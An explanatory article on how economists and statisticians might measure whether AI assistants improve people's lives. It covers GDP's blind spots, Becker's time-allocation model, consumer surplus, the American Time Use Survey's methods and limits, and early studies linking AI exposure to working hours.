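# How to measure whether AI improves people's lives: time use, experience and the value of free services

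## Deciding what would count as a better life

Since the 1930s governments have judged how well off people are mainly by gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of the goods and services a country produces in a year. AI has strengthened an old complaint that GDP misses much of the value of free services and unpaid time. Assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini are free for most users, and people mostly use them outside paid work. *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026) classified about 15 million interactions with Google's AI products from April 2026. Over 86 per cent of the conversations with the consumer assistants concerned leisure, study, the household, health and other matters outside work.

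Before collecting data on whether all this use makes lives better, researchers need to decide what "better" means and what to compare the users' lives with.

### What output, revenue and usage leave out

The people who compile GDP have long warned against treating it as a measure of welfare. In a consultation draft of its 2025 rules for national accounts, the United Nations wrote that GDP and similar totals "cannot and should not be considered a direct measure of wellbeing". In a later draft, it referred more mildly to "limitations".

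Under the United Nations' *Digitalisation*, the draft chapter on digital products in its national accounting rules, statisticians value a commercial firm's output at its price, which is zero for a free product. The cost of running a free assistant still enters GDP indirectly. Advertisers pay the platform and recover the expense in the price of goods such as shampoo or car insurance, or premium subscribers pay enough to cover free users. The main accounts leave out any benefit to users beyond that cost, though a country may publish an optional side account of what households consume from platforms funded by advertising and data.

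Work that moves from the market into the home can lower measured output. According to UNSW BusinessThink's *Why traditional economic measures miss billions in value*, GDP fell with texting revenue when WhatsApp replaced paid text messages, even though consumers gained. Coyle, Codreanu and Turrell (2026), in *AI, household time, and productivity*, warn that AI could have the same effect on productivity statistics, because official figures cover market work far better than household work. If someone replaces a $200 tax preparer with a free chatbot, the tax-preparation industry loses $200 in revenue. Total GDP falls by less, or not at all, if she spends the $200 on something else. Either way, the change in GDP doesn't measure how much better or worse off she is.

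Revenue is also a poor guide to how much people benefit. The economist Avinash Collis surveyed 2,000 American internet users at the end of 2024. In *Measuring the consumer benefits of digital technologies and AI*, Collis estimated that generative AI was worth about $97 billion to its US users that year beyond what they paid, while the companies' revenue was about $7 billion. In an earlier interview for the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *GDP-B* (2025), Collis had put the benefit for the same year at about $50 billion. The gap between the two estimates is a reason for caution about both, but even the lower one is about seven times the revenue.

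Counts of users and messages show how much people choose to use these tools, but heavy use may reflect either benefit or habit. Iscenko and colleagues caution that a user can complete a conversation without reaching a goal or saving any time. In the survey behind *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), workers who had used generative AI in the previous week reported that it cut their working time by an average of 3.8 per cent. About half reported almost no change, and a few said their work had taken longer.

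Heavy use can also be a sign of a problem elsewhere. Government services and civic duties take up almost twenty times as large a share of Americans' non-work conversations with Google's assistants as of their time. That may be because the assistants are good at helping with these tasks, or because the forms are badly designed. Message counts may also fall as an assistant becomes more useful, because it can settle in one exchange what used to take ten.

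### The household as a small factory

Economists traditionally placed production in firms and consumption in homes. Becker's *A Theory of the Allocation of Time* (1965) instead treated the household as a "small factory" that combines bought goods with its members' time to produce what they want, such as a meal, a clean shirt or an evening at the theatre. Paid work by then took less than a third of all hours in most countries, so Becker thought the efficiency of the remaining time might matter more to welfare than the efficiency of work.

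The model rests on two limits. Money spent on goods cannot exceed income, and hours spent on everything cannot exceed the hours there are. Write *pᵢ* and *xᵢ* for the price and quantity of the goods that go into activity *i*, *tᵢ* for the hours that go into it, *H* for hours of paid work, *w* for the hourly wage, *V* for other income and *T* for total hours:

Σ *pᵢxᵢ* = *V* + *wH*  and  Σ *tᵢ* = *T* − *H*

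Because a person can turn hours into money by working more, the two limits collapse into one:

Σ (*pᵢxᵢ* + *wtᵢ*) = *V* + *wT*

Becker called the right-hand side full income, the most money a person could have if they spent every hour working for pay. The left-hand side gives the full cost of each activity, which includes both the goods and the time it uses.

Suppose a hospital receptionist earns $20 an hour and spends two hours a week on household paperwork, such as bills, insurance claims and school forms. Valued at her wage, that time costs her $40 a week. If a free AI assistant cuts the paperwork to an hour and a half, the cost falls to $30. She can then have more of everything else, although her wage, her income and the length of her week are unchanged.

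The $20 figure assumes that Carol could work one more hour at her usual wage, which many people cannot do. Heckman (2014), in *Introduction to A Theory of the Allocation of Time by Gary Becker*, notes that Becker's general version can fix this because it lets the price of an hour differ between uses. Heckman also reports a deeper criticism, raised later by others, that the model gives no value to the time spent producing. For example, an assistant that reads a child's bedtime story saves the parent twenty minutes, but the parent may have wanted to spend that time reading to the child.

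The theory also doesn't settle how Carol will use her half hour. When paperwork takes less time, she may do more of it, such as an insurance appeal she would otherwise have dropped. Having more time to spare may also lead her to do more of most things, including watching television. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026) applies this logic to records of internet browsing. It estimates how much adopting ChatGPT changes the time households spend on productive and leisure browsing, and infers from that how much more productive they became.

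To separate production from leisure, economists use the third-party test, which goes back to the home economist Margaret Reid in 1934. An activity is household production if you could in principle pay somebody else to do it. Cooking, cleaning, childcare and Carol's paperwork therefore count, but sleeping and watching a film don't, because nobody can do them for someone else. Eustat's *Delimitation of household production in the Satellite Account*, which gives the Basque statistics office's working definition, adds that the activity must yield something people could exchange. Leisure is the time left after paid work, household production, schooling and personal care, though studies differ on which activities they count as leisure.

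Coyle and colleagues suggest that the "somebody else" in the third-party criterion might now be an algorithm. That would be a mistake for anyone comparing one year with another, because the boundary of production would shift with each new model, and an hour of writing poems for pleasure could be reclassified as production. Wood (1997) raised an older objection in *The First World/Third Party Criterion*, arguing that the test imposes an implicit market standard on unpaid work. This objection is strongest for care. A hired sitter could only partly replace a parent who sits up with a frightened child, yet the test treats the two as doing the same job.

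### Three ideas of welfare

Becker's budget describes what an AI assistant can change. Whether the change is an improvement depends on how one defines welfare, and researchers who study AI use three definitions.

One view is that people are better off when they get more of what they prefer. Economists measure this by consumer surplus, which is what a good is worth to its user beyond the price paid. For a free service, researchers look for the smallest payment that would persuade the user to give it up. Economists have defended this view because it lets people judge what is good for them instead of leaving that to officials. Consumer surplus can also be expressed in dollars. Collis and colleagues at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab propose using it as the basis for a companion to GDP, called GDP-B, and argue that a government could use GDP-B to estimate what a regulation would cost consumers.

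They acknowledge that consumer surplus does not measure happiness, that their figures do not yet allow for addiction, and that they cannot capture harm to others, such as any contribution of social media to political polarisation. They also acknowledge that the method fails for goods people need to survive, because nobody can say whether the right answer is $1 million or $10 million. Adding up such valuations gives the rich more weight, because a rich person parts with a dollar more easily than a poor one. The method also takes preferences as given, so it would count a bad habit as valuable if a person demanded a lot of money to break it.

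Another approach is to measure how much time people have at their disposal, using time diaries or, over a whole life, lifetime leisure. Everyone has 168 hours a week, so this approach avoids the problem that a dollar is worth more to a poor person than to a rich one. The political philosopher Robert Goodin has defended control over one's time as a form of freedom. In 2016 the economists Charles Jones and Peter Klenow counted leisure alongside income. In her comment on the report by Iscenko and colleagues, Coyle concludes that GDP per head overstates the American lead over France and Germany in living standards, because the French and Germans have more leisure.

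However, free hours matter because of what people do with them, and having many, as unemployed people do, does not guarantee a better life. Counting hours also leaves out quality, and Iscenko and colleagues expect many of AI's gains at home to come as better results in the same time. The hours an activity takes are not a good guide to where AI could help either, since sleeping and eating take up much of life and an assistant can do neither for anyone. *LifeVal* (2026), a test of AI models on personal tasks, ran into this problem with time-use surveys and added a survey of 3,837 people on what they would pay for help.

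The remaining idea is that a good life is one that feels good, or one that the person living it judges to be good. Jeremy Bentham held the first version, and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman revived it and set out to measure it. Researchers measure this experienced well-being by asking people how they feel at moments during the day. For the second version they measure evaluative well-being, typically by asking people to rate their life as a whole from 0 to 10. The two can differ, as when the mother of a newborn reports exhausted days and a life that has never been better. Both leave out things that people want for reasons other than feeling, such as finishing a degree or knowing the truth about an illness. People also get used to improvements, so their answers may stop reflecting a real gain that they would still refuse to give up.

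For much of what AI does, the three ideas give the same answer. They give different answers for someone who talks to a companion chatbot until two every morning. He would want a large sum to stop, so his consumer surplus is high. His time diary shows long evenings of leisure. His mood the next day may be poor, and his rating of his own life may go either way. Better data will not remove this disagreement, because it is about what to want for him. Collis favours a dashboard that shows GDP, surplus and happiness side by side. In May 2026 an expert group appointed by the UN Secretary-General proposed a dashboard for national progress, with 31 indicators according to Asianet Newsable. A dashboard shows the disagreement, but readers still have to choose which measure to follow.

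### Compared with what

All of these measures need a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened to the same people without the AI system. Nobody can observe it, because a person can't both have the assistant and go without it in the same month.

Comparing users with non-users looks like a way round the problem and is usually a trap, since the two groups differed before AI arrived. Across American occupations, Iscenko and colleagues found that median earnings 1 per cent higher go with over 2.5 per cent more intensive use of Gemini for work. High earners tend to have better health, longer working hours and more money to spend on help at home. Let *Y* be any measure of welfare, *Y*₁ its value for a person with the assistant and *Y*₀ its value for the same person without it. Then

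average *Y*₁ of users − average *Y*₀ of non-users = (average *Y*₁ − *Y*₀ of users) + (average *Y*₀ of users − average *Y*₀ of non-users)

The first bracket on the right is the effect of the assistant on the people who use it. The second is selection bias, the gap between users and non-users that would have existed without the assistant. Suppose that users have 30 hours of leisure a week and non-users 33, and that the assistant gives each user half an hour. Without it, users would have had 29.5 hours, so the selection bias is minus 3.5 hours. Added to the half-hour gain, this makes AI appear to reduce leisure by three hours in the raw comparison.

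Statistical adjustment for income and education removes the bias that researchers can see, but it doesn't account for people's motives. They may well take up an assistant because their paperwork has just got worse. Comparing Carol with herself a month earlier also fails if that month was April, when taxes are due. Asking her how much time she saved requires her to guess how long the month's work would have taken without the assistant. The 3.8 per cent time saving that workers reported is an average of such guesses.

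Randomly assigning who gets the assistant makes the two groups alike on average in income, motives, health and everything else, whether or not anyone has measured it. Any differences that remain between the groups at the start are due to chance, and they tend to shrink as the groups grow. When a billion people already use a service, researchers often pay randomly chosen users to stop instead. The results cover only the people who agreed to take part, over the weeks the trial lasted, and the comparison goes wrong if the assistant also affects the people who do without it.

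### Carol's half hour, measured four ways

The half hour is an assumption, the same figure that Iscenko and colleagues used for illustration. It is nearly 3 per cent of the 17.8 hours a week that the average American spends on household production. Suppose it is exactly right, and Carol spends it in the garden with a friend.

GDP does not change, apart from any advertising she sees. If she takes out a $20 subscription, it rises by $20 a month, whether the assistant saves her half an hour or half a day. If she spends the saved half hour on paid work, GDP rises by about $10 a week, but she gives up that time in the garden with her friend.

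A time diary covers one day. In the American Time Use Survey, the main US source, respondents go through the previous day from start to finish. If Carol does her paperwork on Sundays, six diary days in seven will contain none of it. A Sunday diary will show 90 minutes of household management and 30 minutes of socialising, but not that the household management used to take 120 minutes. The effect appears only in averages over many people, where Carol's saving comes to 4.3 minutes a day. That is close to the shift of about five minutes that Coyle and colleagues report for most detailed activities in the survey over the two decades to 2024.

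A mood survey would ask Carol at random moments how she feels, say from 0 to 10. Suppose she rates paperwork a 4 and time in the garden a 7. She is awake for about 112 hours a week, so moving half an hour from paperwork to the garden raises her average by 3 × 0.5 ÷ 112, or a little over 0.01 points. If the assistant also makes the remaining 90 minutes of paperwork less maddening, raising her rating from 4 to 5, that adds 1 × 1.5 ÷ 112, the same amount again. A diary would leave out this second gain. If someone asked Carol to rate her life as a whole, she would almost certainly give the same number as last year.

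In a choice experiment, a researcher offers Carol money to go without AI for a month, varying the sum at random between participants. Collis used amounts from $1 to $400. AI saves Carol about two hours and ten minutes a month, worth $43 at her own wage, or $26 at the $12.02 an hour that US government statisticians use for housework. If she cared only about time, she would turn down $20 and accept $55. If she has also come to dread forms, she may turn down $55 as well. The experiment would then record a larger benefit, but it couldn't show whether the assistant had caused the dread. The wording of the offer also matters. Collis asked people to give up all generative AI tools. If the offer covered only one brand, Carol could accept $3 and switch to a rival.

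## Recording how people spend their days

Carol's half hour will show up in a time diary only if an interviewer asks her about the right day, she remembers it, and a coder classifies her paperwork under the right heading. The US Census Bureau has done this interviewing and coding for the Bureau of Labor Statistics since 2003, through the American Time Use Survey. Google's researchers used the survey's categories to sort AI conversations, so much of what economists can learn about AI at home depends on how the survey works.

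### One person, one day

Statisticians draw the sample from households that have just finished the Current Population Survey, the monthly interviews used to calculate the US unemployment rate. According to the *Supporting Statement for American Time Use Survey*, they select about 2,050 households a month, choose one member aged 15 or over from each, and assign that person a day of the week at random. Each weekday gets 10 per cent of the sample, and Saturday and Sunday get 25 per cent each.

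Suppose Carol is assigned Sunday. An interviewer phones her on Monday to ask about the day before and, if she doesn't answer, keeps trying on Mondays for up to eight weeks. The interviewer may not call on Tuesday and ask about Monday instead. In a 2001 field test, allowing that kind of switch raised the response rate by about four percentage points, but it brought in too many Wednesdays and too few Fridays. Using simulated data, Jay Stewart found that it also brings in too many days spent away from home. If Carol missed Monday's call because she was out, a Tuesday call would ask her about the day she was out.

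The interviewer starts at 4 a.m. on Sunday and works forward to 4 a.m. on Monday, asking Carol what she did next, how long it took, where she was and who was with her. Because the diary day starts at 4 a.m., a conversation with a companion chatbot from 11 p.m. to 2 a.m. is recorded as one three-hour session. A midnight boundary would split it between two days. In early tests, people listed their activities without saying how long each one lasted, so interviewers now ask for durations from the start.

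Afterwards a different interviewer turns Carol's answers into six-digit codes, and the Census Bureau verifies the coding of every diary. The codes have three levels, starting with 17 broad categories. Cleaning the kitchen falls under household activities (02), then housework (0201), then interior cleaning (020101). Coders follow detailed rules for borderline cases. Filling in her own insurance claim counts as household management, but filling in one for her husband counts as helping a household member, because the form benefits only him. Making her son's breakfast counts as cooking, and watching television with him counts as leisure.

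Half of the diaries describe weekends, which make up only two days in seven, so a plain average would exaggerate leisure. Statisticians correct for this by giving each diary a weight:

*T̄ⱼ* = Σ *wᵢTᵢⱼ* / Σ *wᵢ*

Here *Tᵢⱼ* is the time that respondent *i* spent on activity *j*, and *wᵢ* is the number of person-days that the respondent's diary represents. The weights also compensate for groups of people who answer less often. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026), which covers 2025, Americans averaged 4.60 hours of leisure and sport on weekdays and 6.48 hours at weekends and on holidays. The weighted average is 5.16 hours, about 23 minutes less than the midpoint of 5.54 hours.

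The bureau released those figures on 25 June 2026, almost 18 months after the first diaries. Anyone who wants to compare AI use in April 2026 with diaries from the same month will have to wait until mid-2027.

### Why not simply ask?

It would be much cheaper to ask people how many hours a week they usually spend on something, or how many hours AI saves them. In March 2026 the Census Bureau asked workers who had used AI in the previous week how much longer their work would have taken without it. Thirty-one per cent answered one to two hours, and a quarter answered less than an hour (*About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week*, 2026). To answer, a worker has to recall the whole week, pick out the tasks in which AI helped, and guess how long they would have taken without it.

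Filling in a diary is easier. Carol reports what she did yesterday in order, and remembering one activity helps her remember the next. Her answers have to add up to 24 hours, so she can't overstate her housework without reporting less time for something else, such as sleep or television. She also doesn't have to decide what counts as housework, because coders apply the same definition to everyone. Sociologists who have compared the two methods found that people who claim very long working weeks record much shorter ones in diaries. Part of that gap is a statistical effect, because people who overestimate their hours are more likely to be among those claiming the longest weeks.

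The drawback, as with Carol's Sunday paperwork, is that a single day is a poor guide to one person's habits.

Memory also fades quickly. In other diary surveys, people who filled in the diary more than 24 hours after the day had ended listed 14 to 25 per cent fewer activities than people who filled it in as they went along. American interviewers call the next day, which limits the loss, but people probably forget short activities most, and much AI use is short. A two-minute question to a chatbot while cooking may never come up in the interview. In 2002 the research organisation NORC tested whether sending people a blank diary in advance would help. Half of the 450 participants received the form, which added to their burden without improving the data. In 2024 the bureau sought approval for a further study of how people remember activities and times (Williams and Kaplan, 2024, *Submission of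 Materials for ATUS Time and Activity Recall Research*).

### Who answers the phone

In the 2001 field test of the American Time Use Survey, 69 per cent of the people selected gave an interview. The average response rate fell to 45.1 per cent for 2016 to 2018, according to *ATUS 1220-0175 Supporting Statement B*, and to 35.7 per cent for 2021 to 2023. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey Technical Note* reports about 7,700 interviews in 2024. There were about 6,100 in 2025, or roughly one in four eligible people if as many were eligible as in 2021 to 2023.

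Part of the latest drop came from the federal government shutdown. Interviewers made no calls from 1 October to 12 November 2025, so no diaries exist for 30 September to 11 November. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Federal Government Shutdown*, the diaries from 12 November to 30 December represent the whole final quarter. Thanksgiving would therefore carry nearly double its normal weight. The bureau has historically found little seasonal variation in time use, but it cannot measure how much the gap distorted the 2025 averages. Comparisons of 2024 with 2025 that look for an effect of AI need to allow for the gap.

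A low response rate distorts the results less if the people who answer live much like those who don't. Most of the bureau's checks have been reassuring. Earp and Edgar compared employment among respondents and non-respondents in 2014 and found no significant difference. Abraham and colleagues found little sign that busy people avoid the survey. But Abraham, Helms and Presser found in 2009 that respondents were more likely to be volunteers, which raised the estimate of volunteering. People with weaker ties to their communities were also harder to reach. The bureau discards diaries with fewer than five activities or more than three hours unaccounted for, and a disproportionate number of these come from older women.

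Most of these studies date from years when far more people answered. None could test whether heavy AI users are more or less willing than others to spend time on the phone with a government interviewer, which is the most important question here.

### What AI looks like in a diary

The survey has no code for using AI, and coders classify activities by their purpose. If Carol asks a chatbot to explain a hospital bill, that counts as household management. If her son asks one about his chemistry homework, that counts as education, and using one to compare washing machines counts as shopping. Chatting with an assistant for its own sake would go under computer use for leisure. A conversation with a companion chatbot would probably also go there, because the survey's category for socialising is for face-to-face contact. Coding by purpose makes sense for a survey of how people live, but the data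 can't distinguish an hour of paperwork done with an assistant from one done without.

Much AI use also happens alongside something else. The interviewer asks which activity was the main one and, if the person can't choose, records the one mentioned first. If Carol asks a chatbot about her insurance while watching a film, and says the film was her main activity, her diary will record only the film. Until 2012, interviewers also noted a second activity if people volunteered one. They stopped after Robert Drago found that these reports covered far less time than those in surveys that ask about second activities systematically. Asking "Were you doing anything else?" after every entry would tire people on the phone.

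Childcare is the one exception, and it suggests how much time a list of main activities can leave out. After the diary, interviewers ask parents when they had a child under 13 in their care while doing other things. In 2025 adults living with a child under 13 averaged 5.1 hours a day of this care, none of it recorded as a main activity.

Help that removes a task altogether is the hardest to detect in a time diary. If an AI agent renews Carol's car registration overnight, her diary will include neither the renewal nor the agent. At most, a statistician could see that average time on household management had fallen, but couldn't tell whether AI, online banking or a simpler tax form was responsible. Diaries also don't record better results achieved in the same time, such as healthier dinners.

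Adding a column to written diaries can deal with some of this. The UK's 2014–15 time-use survey had a column where people recorded whether they were using a smartphone, tablet or computer during each activity. A similar column for AI would show which minutes involved it, at least when people noticed they were using it.

American statisticians plan to ask about AI, though possibly in less detail. In July 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) invited comments by 8 September on new AI questions for the American Time Use Survey. The District of Columbia Sociological Society's *Comment on changes to American Time Use Survey* (2026) reproduces the main points. For two years from January 2027, interviewers would ask whether people have used AI tools and for which tasks. The bureau said that no federal survey yet links a person's AI use to a detailed record of their activities. FedScoop's *Labor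 seeks public feedback ahead of nationwide AI survey launch* (2026) reported that the bureau still needed clearance from the White House's Office of Management and Budget when it published the notice.

If the bureau keeps to its usual timetable, the first results will come out around June 2028. Researchers will then be able to compare how people who use AI and people who don't spend their days, but the comparison will be subject to the selection bias described earlier. The survey interviews each person only once, so researchers won't be able to check how the same person spent their days before they started using AI.

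### Sorting conversations into diary categories

Chat logs, by contrast, record AI use in detail but nothing about the rest of the user's day. Iscenko and colleagues tried to connect the logs to the survey by sorting conversations with Google's AI into the survey's categories.

The team took 14,653,926 interactions from 6 to 19 April 2026. Software removed names, contact details and similar information, and a classifier separated work-related interactions from the rest. Google's Gemini models summarised each conversation. Another program grouped similar summaries into clusters, and the models matched each cluster to a diary code, working down from broad categories to fine ones. The team discarded clusters with fewer than ten users. To test the sorting, they generated artificial conversations whose correct codes they knew and counted how often the system assigned the right one. They also had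 people judge its choices.

For life at home, they kept about 10 million conversations from the Gemini app and from AI Mode, the chat version of Google's search engine. Worldwide, 13.5 per cent of these conversations were about work, 26.4 per cent about leisure and socialising, 20.7 per cent about education, 11 per cent about household activities and 9 per cent about personal care. For the United States alone, they compared each category's share of non-work conversations with its share of people's time, excluding sleep and paid work.

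| Diary category | Share of conversations relative to share of time |
|---|---|
| Government services and civic obligations | almost 20 times as large |
| Professional and personal care services | over 7 times as large |
| Education | 5.8 times as large |
| Consumer purchases | nearly 3 times as large |
| Leisure and socialising; household activities | roughly equal |
| Eating and drinking | about 18 times smaller |

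The gap for government and civic tasks is the largest in the data, at a factor of almost twenty. That is a little more than one order of magnitude, not the several that Coyle and colleagues describe.

AI may not save the most time in the categories with the highest ratio of conversation share to time share, because those categories are often small. Americans have about 700 minutes a day outside sleep and paid work. If government tasks take up 0.2 per cent of that time and 4 per cent of conversations, the ratio is twenty, but the tasks take only 1.4 minutes a day. An assistant that eliminated them would save each person about ten minutes a week. Cooking and cleaning take far longer, so a small improvement there could be worth more, even though few people ask a chatbot about them.

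A conversation may also be much shorter or longer than the activity it concerns. Someone might spend twenty seconds asking who starred in a two-hour film. Iscenko and colleagues found that most conversations about productive household tasks dealt with planning and organising, so the physical work still had to be done. Shares also add up to 100%, so if students ask fewer questions during the holidays, cooking's share of conversations rises even when nobody asks more about cooking.

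The two sources also cover different people, since the conversations come from Google's users and the minutes come from all Americans aged 15 and over. People aged 15 to 19 spend 3.45 hours a day on education, compared with about two minutes for those aged 45 to 54. If Gemini's users are younger than the population, education would make up an outsized share of their conversations even if students relied on AI no more than anyone else.

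Classification is another source of error. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (*What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, 2026) surveyed American workers about how they use AI and compared the answers with measures based on chat logs. They found that the measures based on logs tend to overcount generic activities common to many occupations. They studied only paid work, but a vague request such as "help me write an email" is no easier to classify when someone makes it at home.

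Two of the study's more striking claims are weaker than they seem. Its conversations span activities that fill about 98 per cent of Americans' waking time. This figure shows how varied the questions are and almost nothing about how much of the day AI affects, because a modest number of questions about recipes is enough to add all the hours people spend cooking. The study also found that people asked about medical, legal, financial and government matters disproportionately during office hours. Around half of these conversations took place outside office hours, but about 64 per cent would have if people had asked evenly through their waking time. This weakens the team's suggestion that AI may be acting like an office that never closes.

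The mapping does help researchers decide where to look. If AI is changing how Americans spend their time, the effect should appear first in homework, shopping research and paperwork, and hardly at all in eating or washing.

### How small a change the survey can find

Suppose that AI really does give the average adult an extra half hour of leisure a week, or 4.3 minutes a day. Whether the survey could pick this up depends on the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true change that a study of a given size would usually find. For a comparison of average leisure in two years, with *n* diaries in each, the formula is

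minimum detectable effect = 2.8 × SD × √(2/*n*)

SD is the standard deviation, which measures how much leisure varies from one diary to another. The factor √(2/*n*) appears because chance affects the averages of both years. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 and 0.84. A difference has to be 1.96 standard errors from zero to be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level, and adding 0.84 means that a real change of the calculated size will reach that threshold four times in five.

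Leisure time varies widely. People aged 35 to 44 average 3.9 hours a day and those over 75 average 7.4, and the same person may have one hour on a Tuesday and ten on a Saturday. The bureau's annual release gives averages without standard deviations, so this calculation assumes a standard deviation of 200 minutes. With 7,700 diaries a year, the minimum detectable effect is 2.8 × 200 × √(2/7,700), or 9.0 minutes a day. That is just over an hour a week, twice the change in question.

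Turning the formula round gives the sample needed to detect 4.3 minutes:

*n* = 2 × (2.8 × 200 / 4.3)² ≈ 34,000 diaries in each year

| Diaries in each year | Assumed SD (minutes) | Smallest detectable change per day | Per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,100 | 200 | 10.1 minutes | 71 minutes |
| 7,700 | 200 | 9.0 minutes | 63 minutes |
| 7,700 | 250 | 11.3 minutes | 79 minutes |
| 34,000 | 200 | 4.3 minutes | 30 minutes |
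| 53,000 | 250 | 4.3 minutes | 30 minutes |

These figures are slightly optimistic because they are calculated as if every diary were equally informative. Half the diaries come from weekends and have to be weighted down, which can reduce precision as much as losing 15 per cent of the sample.

A larger problem is that some people don't use AI. If half of adults use it and each of them gains half an hour a week, the national average rises by 2.1 minutes a day. Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many diaries, or about 137,000 in each of the two years. The Bureau of Labor Statistics collected nearly 252,000 interviews from 2003 to 2024, fewer than this comparison would need.

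Pooling several years of diaries helps, but at the 2024 rate of interviewing, 34,000 diaries take about four and a half years to collect, and researchers would need that many both before and after. They could use the survey's earlier years for the "before" period. But even if they knew past leisure perfectly, they could not reliably detect a change smaller than 6.4 minutes from a single new year of 7,700 diaries.

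Time freed up by AI is easier to detect in a narrow category than in leisure as a whole. In 2025 Americans spent an average of 0.17 hours a day, or about ten minutes, on household management, which includes Carol's kind of paperwork. Only 18.6 per cent of people did any on a given day, and they spent an average of 55 minutes on it. Again assuming a standard deviation, here 35 minutes, 7,700 diaries a year are enough to detect a change of 1.6 minutes a day, or 11 minutes a week. A fall of half an hour a week would be more than 40 per cent of the time people spend on household management, and the survey would almost certainly detect it.

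If time spent on household management stays flat over the next few years, it will be hard to argue that AI is saving the average American half an hour of paperwork a week. AI could still be saving less time than that, or a little time on each of cooking, shopping and childcare. People could also be doing more paperwork because each form takes less time. If time spent on household management does fall, the survey alone won't be enough to tell whether AI was the cause.

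### Cheaper diaries and other countries

Surveys can collect more diaries by doing without an interviewer. In a light online diary, people record their own day on a phone or computer, usually in slots of about ten minutes, and choose from a short list of activities. The UK's Office for National Statistics has run surveys of this kind since 2020. These diaries cost less, come out sooner and have room for a column of second activities. But a short list blurs distinctions that matter here, such as the one between household management and other chores, and no interviewer is there to ask about gaps in the day.

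The Bureau of Labor Statistics has been testing an online version of its own diary. In a trial in 2021–22, most people were able to report their day, but their answers differed from those that interviewers obtain by phone. The bureau then ran a pilot with 800 people in 2023–24 to find out which activities people leave out when nobody prompts them. If the bureau moves the survey online while AI use is spreading, a shift caused by the new form could easily be mistaken for an effect of AI. Running both versions side by side for a few years would help separate the two effects but would cost more.

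Other countries run diary surveys too, though often several years apart. The Multinational Time Use Study, now based at University College London, takes national surveys going back to the 1960s and recodes them into a common set of activities. It is the best source for long comparisons, such as how housework changed as washing machines spread in different countries. For AI, it can show which trends were already under way, so that later changes can be measured against them. It can't provide recent data until national offices collect it, and its common categories can't be more detailed than the countries' own records allow.

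Phones record people's movements continuously and at almost no cost, but the people whose phones supply the data are not a random sample. Girardini, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral calibration of mobile-phone GPS data for population-representative analyses*, used the American diaries to correct for this. They took one day of location data from each of about 760,000 phone users in Phoenix, Boston and New York, and sorted both the phone records and the diaries into typical patterns of a day. They then gave more weight to the kinds of people and days that the phone data underrepresented. This brought the phone data about 10 per cent closer to the diaries on average. The method still depends on the diary survey, and it identifies only places such as home, work and shops. It could show that Carol had stayed in on Sunday afternoon, but not whether she was filling in forms or watching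 television.

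## Finding out whether AI has changed how time is spent

A time diary shows how people spend their time, but not how they would have spent it without AI. When there is no randomised trial, researchers look for something that made certain people more likely to use AI and had no other effect on how they spent their time. They have tried two candidates, a person's job and the websites a household visited before ChatGPT came out. Other researchers have asked workers how much time AI saves them.

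The results seem to conflict. Americans in jobs that AI can help with appear to be working longer, while Korean workers say their work takes less time. American households that use ChatGPT appear to spend far more time on leisure online.

### Comparing jobs before and after ChatGPT

When OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, it could help with much of a paralegal's work and almost none of a roofer's. Economists rate each occupation with an exposure score, an estimate of how much of the work AI could do or speed up. They then compare how hours changed in jobs with high and low scores, a method they call difference-in-differences:

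effect = (paralegals' hours after − before) − (roofers' hours after − before)

Suppose paralegals go from working 40 hours a week to 41, while roofers go from 40 to 39.5. The estimated effect is 1.5 hours a week, because the method assumes that without ChatGPT the paralegals' hours would have fallen by half an hour, as the roofers' did.

This comparison works only if the two groups' hours would have moved in parallel without ChatGPT, which is doubtful for 2023. Employers were still deciding how much remote work to allow after the pandemic, and most jobs that people can do from home are also jobs that ChatGPT can help with. If working from home changed the length of the working day, the estimated effect of ChatGPT would include that change.

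The method also relies on exposure scores to indicate who uses AI. Bick and colleagues compared several widely used scores with American workers' reports of their own AI use. Depending on the score, exposure explained between 5 and 53 per cent of the variation in adoption across occupations. Clerical workers such as Carol, the hospital receptionist, tend to use AI less than their scores predict.

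### Longer hours in exposed jobs

Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *AI and the Extended Workday*, applied this method to the American Time Use Survey. They took 8,148 respondents from 2022 and 2023, leaving out the technology industry, and multiplied each person's diary day by seven to get a weekly figure. They ranked occupations from 1 to 100 by exposure to generative AI and estimated

weekly hours = *β* × exposure rank × (1 in 2023, 0 in 2022) + adjustments

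The adjustments account for personal characteristics such as age and education, lasting differences between occupations, and anything that affected a whole state or industry in a given year.

The estimate of *β* was 0.075 hours. Weekly work in a job three-quarters of the way up the ranking therefore rose by 50 × 0.075 = 3.75 hours relative to a job a quarter of the way up, which is nearly 11 per cent of the average working week in the sample. Leisure fell by 3.85 hours.

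The size of that effect is very uncertain. The published test statistics imply a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.9 to 6.6 hours. A study this noisy can reliably detect only effects of about 4.1 hours or more, by the standard used earlier for the minimum detectable effect. If the true effect were one hour, the estimate would be statistically significant only about one time in ten, when chance had pushed it to nearly three hours or more.

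Only 12 per cent of employed Americans had used ChatGPT for a work task by July 2023, according to a Pew Research survey cited in *The Household Impact of Generative AI*. A generous assumption is that the share of users was 25 percentage points higher in the more exposed job. If only users' hours changed, each user would then have had to work 15 hours longer a week to produce a gap of 3.75 hours. ChatGPT may have raised expectations of people who didn't use it, but it would have had to do so very quickly, because the diaries cover only one year after its release.

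Jiang and colleagues also studied a longer period, 2004 to 2023, with 124,385 respondents. To score each occupation's exposure to AI, they had a language model rate how closely about 9,000 influential AI patents matched the occupation's tasks, then added up the ratings over the previous five years. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of exposure was associated with 2.25 more hours of work a week and 1.55 fewer hours of leisure. When they compared each occupation only with itself over time, the increase in work was about half as large, at 1.15 hours.

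The longer study is more precise, but it covers a broader set of technologies. Its patents include Microsoft's auto-completion from 2002, Apple's multi-touch gestures and a video doorbell. A link between these patents and long hours may reflect the spread of computers and phones through office work, and it is weak evidence about chatbots. Occupations with many matching patents may also have changed in other ways over twenty years.

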